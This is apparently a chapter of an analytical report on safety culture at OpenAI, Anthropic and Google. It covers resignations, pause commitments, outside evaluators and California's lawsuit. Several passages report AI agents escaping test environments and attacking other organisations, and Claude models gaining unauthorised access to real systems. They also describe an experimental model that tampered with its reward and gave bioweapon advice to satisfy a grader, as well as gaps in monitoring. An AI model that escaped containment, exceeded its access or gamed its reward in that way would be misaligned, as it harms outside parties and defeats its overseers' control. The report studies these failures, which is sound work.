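He called for AI companies to draw much more on safety expertise from other fields, citing nuclear power and aviation as models for the safeguards he wanted. He also said that before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers should develop the science needed to be sure that those systems, and any they help create, will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

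Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the opposite case by comparing AI safety to road safety, according to the Los Angeles Times. They wrote that societies made cars safe enough for widespread use with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, rather than stopping people from driving. They believed that AI would be safer if many people had access to it and society could adapt as problems appeared.

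The right comparison depends largely on how bad a single failure could be and whether anyone could repair the damage. Road safety improved over decades in which many people died, but no single crash threatened everyone else. A nuclear plant has to satisfy regulators before it starts up because one accident can make a region uninhabitable. A chatbot's wrong answer is more like a car crash. Agents that break out of a test and attack another company are harder to classify. The harm in July was limited and OpenAI could respond, but the company had not chosen to take that risk in public and did not know it was taking it.

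The July attack also shows a gap in iterative deployment. It happened during a test of an unreleased model, and releasing models gradually, however cautiously, can't protect outsiders from harm that a model causes before release.

Robinson's proposals also have difficulties. Much of aviation's expertise came from investigating crashes, so borrowing it would not eliminate trial and error. Some alignment researchers also need highly capable models for their experiments, so a company could find it hard to produce the new science before the new models. The Superalignment team's weak-to-strong study was one attempt to work around this problem.

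OpenAI replied that it made sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It also pointed to its growing work with outside evaluators and real-time monitoring that could catch problem behaviour earlier in training. The summer and autumn pauses support OpenAI's claim that it slows down. They also support Robinson's account of its method, because each pause followed an incident.

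His evidence differs from that of the Superalignment researchers, who knew how much compute one research team received. He had worked on the reports for a dozen launches and could compare them. His main subject was care, which is much harder to measure than compute, and he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular promise. Like the governance explanation, his argument blames culture. It differs in implying that replacing one firm's leaders with people from another would change little if the same culture exists across Silicon Valley.

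### Outside assessors and Altman's pledge

The evaluators OpenAI mentioned in its reply had already worked inside the company that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

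The two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that they could not take with them. The company received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently reveal anything OpenAI removed. They expected later reviews to be more open.

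On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, as Anthropic had just pledged to do. Later that month, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
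| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | It may publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | The review covers one run and is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | The work lasts six weeks, and results on models used only inside OpenAI stay private |
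| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's project is the most detailed. Its team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim matters most after the events of the summer, because it concerns what the models have already done outside tests.

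The assessments are also meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company must state what it is relying on, so a reviewer can look for the weakest claim. OpenAI agreed to give Transluce some of the documentation behind its safety cases, along with test results. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors help protect it from confirming its own beliefs, which a safety case read only by the people who wrote it would do little to prevent.

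Critics welcomed the assessors but objected to the limits on their work. thezvi considered all four good choices and noted that OpenAI had appointed them voluntarily, but he thought their access was nothing like an employee's. The projects are short, the assessors can't read internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules and keeps its commitments. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called METR's project extremely narrow, though he thought the agreements were reasonable as a first step.

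The three dismissed researchers thought the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted, and saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked his colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. The researchers were not neutral, having just lost their jobs, but readers can compare the published terms with the pledge.

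The critics are right about November on that comparison. An employee with Slack access could follow an argument between teams, find out who had objected to a launch and ask them why. If a researcher told an assessor that managers had rushed a test, Apollo's terms did not let it publish this on the researcher's word alone. It could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's safety teams came from employees speaking to journalists, who have no such restriction.

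OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House agreement, which may well be true, but it did not mention Altman's promise. It described the agreements as a first phase and said it had to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Reuters reported that AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Competition does create this risk, but OpenAI knew about its competitors when Altman made the promise.

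The terms are nonetheless better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo's team is three times the size of the two nonprofits' teams combined, and it will stay for months instead of three weeks. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports but may not remove findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a second, longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results influence releases. If that goes ahead, outsiders could learn something about how much authority OpenAI's safety staff have.

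### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation it controls. None of the allegations has yet been tested at trial. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes them "on information and belief", meaning the state believes they are true but has not proved them.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the July attack on a culture at OpenAI that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety and accountability. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and "consistently and aggressively" continued its tests despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because the company knew the models were dangerous and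 tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Monitoring is central to the case. According to Bonta, OpenAI had told the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight. But he alleges that in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. In the complaint's introduction, he blames the failure on missing safeguards and the company's priorities, not on a shortage of safety staff. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reported.

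Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models while it trains and experiments on them. This is not necessarily reckless, because testers often have to remove the safeguards that would make a model refuse in order to learn how dangerous it could be. But the company then has to rely on the test environment and the monitors instead, and both failed in July.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The company had publicly disclosed fewer cases. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the cases are OpenAI's own reports and not 80 separate cyberattacks. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was. A company that watches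 its agents closely will find more incidents, so a rival's lower number would not prove that its testing was safer.

The state alleges unfair competition, based partly on misleading statements about safety, and a public nuisance, which under California law is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. An order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter much more than the penalties to a company with quarterly revenue of $10 billion.

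OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company took misalignment seriously and, since the attack, had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions or goals.

He is right that other developers have had similar incidents, which is evidence against blaming OpenAI's leadership alone. But Bonta is suing over OpenAI's decisions to run particular tests in a particular environment, and other companies' failures would not make those decisions safe.

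The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the case proceeds and the court orders the release of internal documents, the state could ask who decided to leave the July tests unmonitored, which researchers had objected, and how much compute or time it would have taken to heed them.

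## Anthropic: a company founded by people who left, and those who left it

OpenAI's spokesperson was right that other developers, including Anthropic, had also lost control of their models. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for the same customers, chips and researchers, but it has different founders and owners, and says that it puts safety first. It should therefore have avoided most of the same problems if OpenAI's safety teams lost out mainly because of its leaders, but had many of them if competition was to blame.

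### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei had worked on the risks of AI since 2016. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to keep the "merge-and-assist" clause of OpenAI's charter, under which the company might stop competing with other developers and start working with them. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled to The New Yorker, in a passage that thezvi quotes.

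Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this. According to Amodei's notes, Altman later told him and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having told them this. He told the magazine he had accused the two only of "political behavior". In 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

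Amodei wrote that the problem with OpenAI was "Sam himself", and Altman's alleged denials support that view. But the quarrel over the merger clause also had a commercial cause. The clause gave OpenAI a way out of a race, and OpenAI gave Microsoft, which was paying for its computers, a veto over using it. A more candid chief executive would have told his colleagues about the veto, but he would still have needed Microsoft's money. The account relies heavily on Amodei's own notes and memory.

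All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior jobs, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023). They said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start. They also planned to hand control of the board to a group of experts whose financial benefit from the company's success would be limited. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had similar independence in 2023 but lost within five days of using it, so the legal arrangement alone is weak evidence that Anthropic's experts would win a dispute with its chief executive.

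The founders planned to compete with other AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic builds advanced models carefully and other companies copy its methods because customers and job candidates want them to. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

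### Safety researchers who changed employers

Anthropic's reputation attracted people from OpenAI. Leike joined in May 2024, soon after he resigned from OpenAI over compute and priorities, and Schulman followed in August. OpenAI lost two successive heads of its alignment work within three months, though both stayed in the AI industry.

Leike's research at Anthropic can only partly make up for his absence from safety work on OpenAI's own models. Alignment researchers publish many of their methods, and OpenAI can use anything he publishes, but he can no longer examine its unreleased models or argue for more compute at its meetings. Counting safety researchers across all companies would miss that loss, while the number who left OpenAI would overstate the loss to the field.

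Schulman has since moved again. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces a list of people who signed an open letter in July 2026, where he appears as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, the company Murati co-founded.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading companies followed with similar frameworks. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to withhold any model for which it lacked the required safeguards, and to pause development of more capable models until those safeguards were in place. It made this promise without waiting for other developers to agree to do the same.

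Anthropic changed some details of its safety policy before it changed the promise to pause. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth safety level by the time it built a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the third level, because its testers found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not met its 2023 commitment. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level.

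That addressed only half of the complaint. The original commitment also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was approaching the next level, and the 2025 policy did not include them. Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website, but not in the main summary of revisions. This small case shows that Anthropic could rewrite a safety commitment before it became inconvenient, and that outsiders had to compare versions to notice.

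Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the promise to pause. Anthropic now has to delay development and release only while it has a significant lead over its competitors, and only until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead and finds a problem that would take six months to fix. Under the old promise, it would have waited six months. Under the new policy, it has to wait only about two, and may then continue with four months of work left on the fix. If it is level with OpenAI, it doesn't have to wait. Anthropic may still choose to delay for longer than the policy requires.

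Anthropic explicitly wrote competitors into the condition. Semafor reported in a February 2026 headline that Anthropic had eased its restrictions "to avoid slowing development". Its supporters also had a different justification. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an explanation of the policy by someone who had placed hopes in it, describes company frameworks partly as a way to try out practices that governments could later require. If lawmakers became serious about AI risk, they could treat what most companies already did as a minimum. According to this argument, the commitments never had to be ironclad to serve that purpose.

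This is a reasonable account of how voluntary rules influence legislation, but a less convincing reason to drop the promise to pause. Lawmakers are unlikely to make a practice a legal minimum after the company best known for it has decided that the disadvantages of following it alone are too great.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He accepted that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy, but thought the earlier commitments had done a lot of good because the company treated breaking them as costly. Readers now had to decide whether they trusted its leaders. He overstates the change a little, since a duty to delay while ahead is still a commitment. But Anthropic's lead is hard for outsiders to measure, so they would struggle to tell when it applied.

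The new policy relies more on published plans and reports, in place of fixed thresholds for pausing. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and Anthropic says many of them will need large efforts across the company. It also publishes risk reports on its models. The public can learn more about safety work from these than from a promise to pause, although a company can publish a frank report and continue without pausing.

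The "Marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework is narrower, since it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, while Anthropic's duty lapses if a rival is just close behind. Anthropic also had leaders who had left OpenAI over safety, and they still decided that they could not promise to stop alone. Their decision is strong evidence for the competition explanation, because Anthropic is the company where the governance explanation would least predict it.

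### Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of February 2026. Barrett reported in *AI safety shake-up* (2026) that researchers had publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. In his farewell letter, Sharma wrote that it was hard to let one's values govern one's actions, and that he had seen this in himself, at Anthropic and in society at large. He did not accuse the company of breaking a promise or of denying his team staff or compute.

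For that reason, Sharma's complaint is hard to use as evidence about safety resources. He ran a safety team, and the competition explanation would predict pressure to set values aside, but he applied the complaint to nearly everyone. He also left more than a week before version 3.0 took effect, so the timing does not show that he resigned in protest against it.

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in posts reproduced in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". According to ETV Bharat's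 *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and neither company immediately commented.

Coxon's account is useful because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. His job was to make models more capable, so Anthropic lost no safety staff when he left, and he did not claim that its safety teams were short of resources.

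If he is right, two quite different cultures led to much the same conduct, which is evidence against blaming OpenAI's culture alone. He also describes companies racing because they believe their rivals are dangerous, a more specific motive than ordinary commercial rivalry. A company that races only for profit might slow down if governments made that profitable, but one that fears its rivals would also need some reason to trust them.

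Coxon did not think the race was inevitable. The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes his view that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies "more viable". He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

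Two safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic largely agreed with him in public replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He said many of their staff desperately wanted to slow down.

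These replies suggest a shortage of ideas as well as of staff and compute. If nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, Anthropic cannot get one just by hiring more people, though more people and more time would make finding one more likely.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, wrote that Anthropic had largely escaped this kind of public criticism until then. But people inside the company were already concerned. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed the same open letter as Schulman, including 533 from Anthropic. The signatories wanted tools for slowing automated AI development.

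### Safety work in the spring and summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that by that spring the company was making new reinforcement learning environments faster than it could check them. Each environment contains tasks and rules for rewarding the model, and some have faults that let a model earn the reward by cheating. A person had to judge each environment that Anthropic's automated monitors flagged, and faulty ones were accumulating faster than staff could filter or repair them.

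In April Anthropic froze all changes to the training environments for its main models for about a month while staff rebuilt the system for checking them. They found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and allowed those back only after repairs. As Leike had described at OpenAI, the work of making models more capable had outgrown the work of making them safe, but Anthropic made the capability work wait for the safety work.

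The company later tested what might have happened without these checks. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated, then placed it in simulated hacking tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on making biological weapons. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the hacking simulations.

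This result is useful for deciding how much to spend on safety because it links the dull task of checking training environments to the kind of behaviour seen that summer. However, Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models and had an interest in showing that its investment had worked. The model it deliberately trained badly also had a far larger share of faulty environments in its training than any normal model would.

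In early April, Anthropic also moved staff from other work to a new company-wide effort to protect its systems from theft and from its own models. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily moved off pretraining and reinforcement learning. The product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

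Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed the transfer of engineers among the measures Anthropic took after its models had broken into other companies' systems. The transfer had started in April, well before Anthropic knew about the break-ins, as Fortune (2026) also reported. That timing makes it better evidence of foresight than a response to a scandal would be, but it is weaker evidence of lasting investment because it was temporary.

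The effort did not prevent three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests run by an outside company. The test environment should have had no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic admitted that its new monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some of the riskiest ones live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

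The earliest case happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. It began looking through its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. US Rep. Casar's office argued in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release tests also "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

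Two companies with very different leaders had therefore made the same mistake in the same spring and summer. Both were running large numbers of hacking tests on increasingly capable models without monitoring all of the tests. OpenAI's case was more serious, because its models escaped from a sealed environment, while Anthropic's found a connection that someone had left open.

After the disclosure, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a system that could block suspicious actions as they happened. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand. Axios noted that Anthropic had previously argued it would have no immediate need to pause for safety reasons as long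 as it followed its safeguards.

### Outside evaluators and the delayed training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down. He argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thought this had changed by 2026, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and said Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed.

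Altman matched the pledge the same day, a good example of the Race to the Top working, but the two companies carried it out quite differently. On 15 October Anthropic said that six people from METR had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing what they cover. A month later, OpenAI let METR review a single training run.

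Within weeks, the same evaluator got much wider access at Anthropic than at the other company, although both faced the same rivals and had similar secrets to protect. The choices of the companies' leaders can explain that difference more easily than competition can. But Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open only recently in the talks.

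Anthropic's arrangement has other limits. METR is not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty, have less access, and SecureBio needs approval to publish. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought that neither company had delivered the full promise. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objected that there were too few evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but large banks have whole teams of supervisors with decades of practice. Krell argued that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

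In late November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's share sale, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted the time to better protect its models' weights and improve the models' alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

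These transfers probably set Anthropic back more than April's did. In April it mainly postponed new product features, whereas in November it took people off its next model and delayed that model by six weeks. Amodei pointed out that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, the delay would use up half of its lead.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much of a sacrifice the decision was, because they don't know whether everything else would have been ready in November or what Anthropic did with the chips in the meantime. They will be able to see whether the transferred staff are still doing safety work a year later. For now, the decision fits Amodei's promise on the day of the share sale that the company would take as long as it needed. It is also some evidence against the simplest version of the competition explanation, in which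 no company can slow down unless the others do.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Like Coxon, he was not on a safety team. He quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

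He believes that Anthropic's staff are altruistic and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he thinks the problem starts with these good motives. Employees who believe their company is the one most likely to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify giving up a safety principle to do so. He was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

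Zarkesh supports this with the company's history. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on more capable models at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He counts the removal of the promise to pause as another retreat under competitive pressure. He also notes that Anthropic decided to end business customers' option to have none of their data stored, then changed its mind. He presumably considers this a safety matter because stored data can help a company find misuse.

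He argues that Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals, because the company justifies its speed by saying that others cannot be trusted to lead. The more generously they judge Altman or OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own work. He believes this has made Anthropic too hostile to its competitors and to China, and has held back agreements that might slow everyone down. He noticed how much it had affected his own thinking only after he left.

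Zarkesh cites OpenAI as an example of goodwill because it had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text. Companies normally guard these figures closely, and a shared measure of progress could help them agree on a pace. He admits that OpenAI may favour this measure because it would benefit from it, and that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. He worries that Anthropic could find a reasonable objection to any measure, and might not be able to tell whether its real objection was to losing its lead.

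Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its openness and its work on regulation, and he calls the embedded evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of researchers to safety "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". His argument doesn't depend on Anthropic neglecting safety work, because a company could spend generously on safety and still do harm overall if it made every developer move faster. Counting its safety staff wouldn't reveal this harm.

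Amodei concedes part of the argument in his November essay. He writes that a leading company can pull the others upwards more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and adds in a footnote that the strategy works to some extent from behind. He still believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

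thezvi saw no explanation of how Amodei would find that out. He also objected that if Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough, persuading others to copy them is a poor return for making them all go faster.

The disagreement is partly about how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because Anthropic exists, compared with how much safer other companies have become by imitating it. Nobody has measured this. OpenAI's matching pledge on evaluators supports Amodei's view. The rewritten promise to pause supports Zarkesh's, since Anthropic changed it to protect its position. The delayed training run is evidence against his strongest claim, because Anthropic accepted a risk of falling behind, although only for six weeks and at a time it chose.

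Amodei's legislative proposals include limits on self-improving AI and on the pace of development. A law that slowed every company equally would leave Anthropic's lead intact, so Anthropic's support for such a law does not settle whether Zarkesh is right. A better test would be whether Anthropic supported a rule that slowed it more than OpenAI.

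## Google and Google DeepMind: ethics disputes, faster launches and a growing safety team

OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on outside investors to pay for their models. Google can pay for its AI work from the profits of its other businesses, mainly advertising, so it doesn't need a launch to secure its next round of funding. It still had a bitter dispute over AI ethics two years before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the need to raise money isn't the main reason companies neglect safety.

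### Gebru, Mitchell and a paper on language models

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 Gebru, four Google colleagues and outside researchers wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system that now powers chatbots. Google told her to withdraw it, and after a long argument she lost her job on 2 December.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the email in which Gebru had given colleagues her side, along with the company's reply. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months the policy staff gave her no comments. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. Her own manager could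 read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. She sent a detailed response, which she said Google ignored.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, told staff that Google needed two weeks to review a paper. He said the authors had shared this one a day before the deadline, then submitted it without waiting. Reviewers later found that it overlooked research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Dean wrote that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone he had consulted, and that Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

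Both accounts of the timing could be true, since Gebru could have announced her plan months earlier and still shared the finished paper a day before the deadline. Google's order to withdraw the paper is harder to explain, because reviewers often complain of missing references and authors can usually add them before publication. Dean did not say why a revision would not have been enough.

Google also had a commercial reason to dislike the paper. MIT Technology Review (2020) described language models as a line of research "core to Google's business", and Fortune (2020) noted their use in search engines and digital assistants. This does not prove that Google acted for commercial reasons. Much of Gebru's email was about how Google treated women and Black employees, and she saw the order to retract the paper as another example of that treatment.

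By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal. AI News (2021) reported that several well-known AI experts had also left the company by February.

Google dismissed Mitchell later that month. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents out of its systems. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts can be true, but it is unclear whether Google would have dismissed another manager for the same breach.

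OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, but no rival's chatbot yet threatened Google's products. This kind of conflict can therefore arise without a race between companies, since a company may want to protect a technology it already uses. The dispute was over authority, since nobody accused Google of giving the team too few people or chips. The paper came out in March 2021 anyway, and by then the team had lost both of its leaders.

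### The code red and Bard

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had done much of the research behind such systems but had no chatbot on the market. Employees said the company had been wary of the technology's power and the ethical questions it raised, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023). Late that year, Google executives declared a "code red", according to a New York Post article reposted in Climateer Investing's *Google launched Bard chatbot despite ethics concerns* (2023). Three years later, OpenAI used the same phrase about Google's models.

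Google asked its staff to test Bard shortly before opening the chatbot to the public in March 2023. One tester called it "a pathological liar". Another found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. 9to5Google quotes an employee who wrote that Bard was "worse than useless: please do not launch".

Eighteen current and former employees told Bloomberg that Google was giving its ethical commitments less priority to keep up with competitors (reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023)). According to The Internet Patrol's paraphrase, the company told staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of the new tools or try to kill them.

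Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation team, overruled a risk evaluation in which some of her staff concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai answered that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

The testers' complaints about wrong answers are fairly weak evidence, because every chatbot of the time made such mistakes and Google labelled Bard an experiment. The dispute over the risk evaluation matters more because, even in Gennai's version, executives with products to run made the launch decision and the people who assessed the risks could not stop it. Bloomberg's eighteen sources are a tiny part of Google's workforce, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, but Bloomberg also had internal documents.

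Google's reaction to ChatGPT is unusually good evidence for the competition explanation, because a rival now had a popular product while Google's ownership and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had stayed the same. At OpenAI, the board crisis and the growth of competition came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Google's earlier caution may have been partly commercial, since a chatbot that invents facts could damage trust in its search engine, but the company stopped waiting after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

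In April 2023 Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind, the London AI lab it had bought in 2014. Pichai said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", Fortune (2023) reported. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis took charge of the combined lab, and Dean gave up his management role. A year later Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen employees and found frustration at the move from research to products, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

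Early in 2024 Gennai left her post and Google split up her team of about 30. A spokesperson said 90 percent of its members had moved to the trust and safety department, which fights abuse of Google's services, while the rest stayed where they were. The WIRED article *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* found no sign of layoffs. Google therefore kept the staff, which fits the reorganisation explanation. But reviewing products before launch differs from dealing with abuse afterwards, and managers who count both as safety work would not notice if pre-launch review shrank.

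### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

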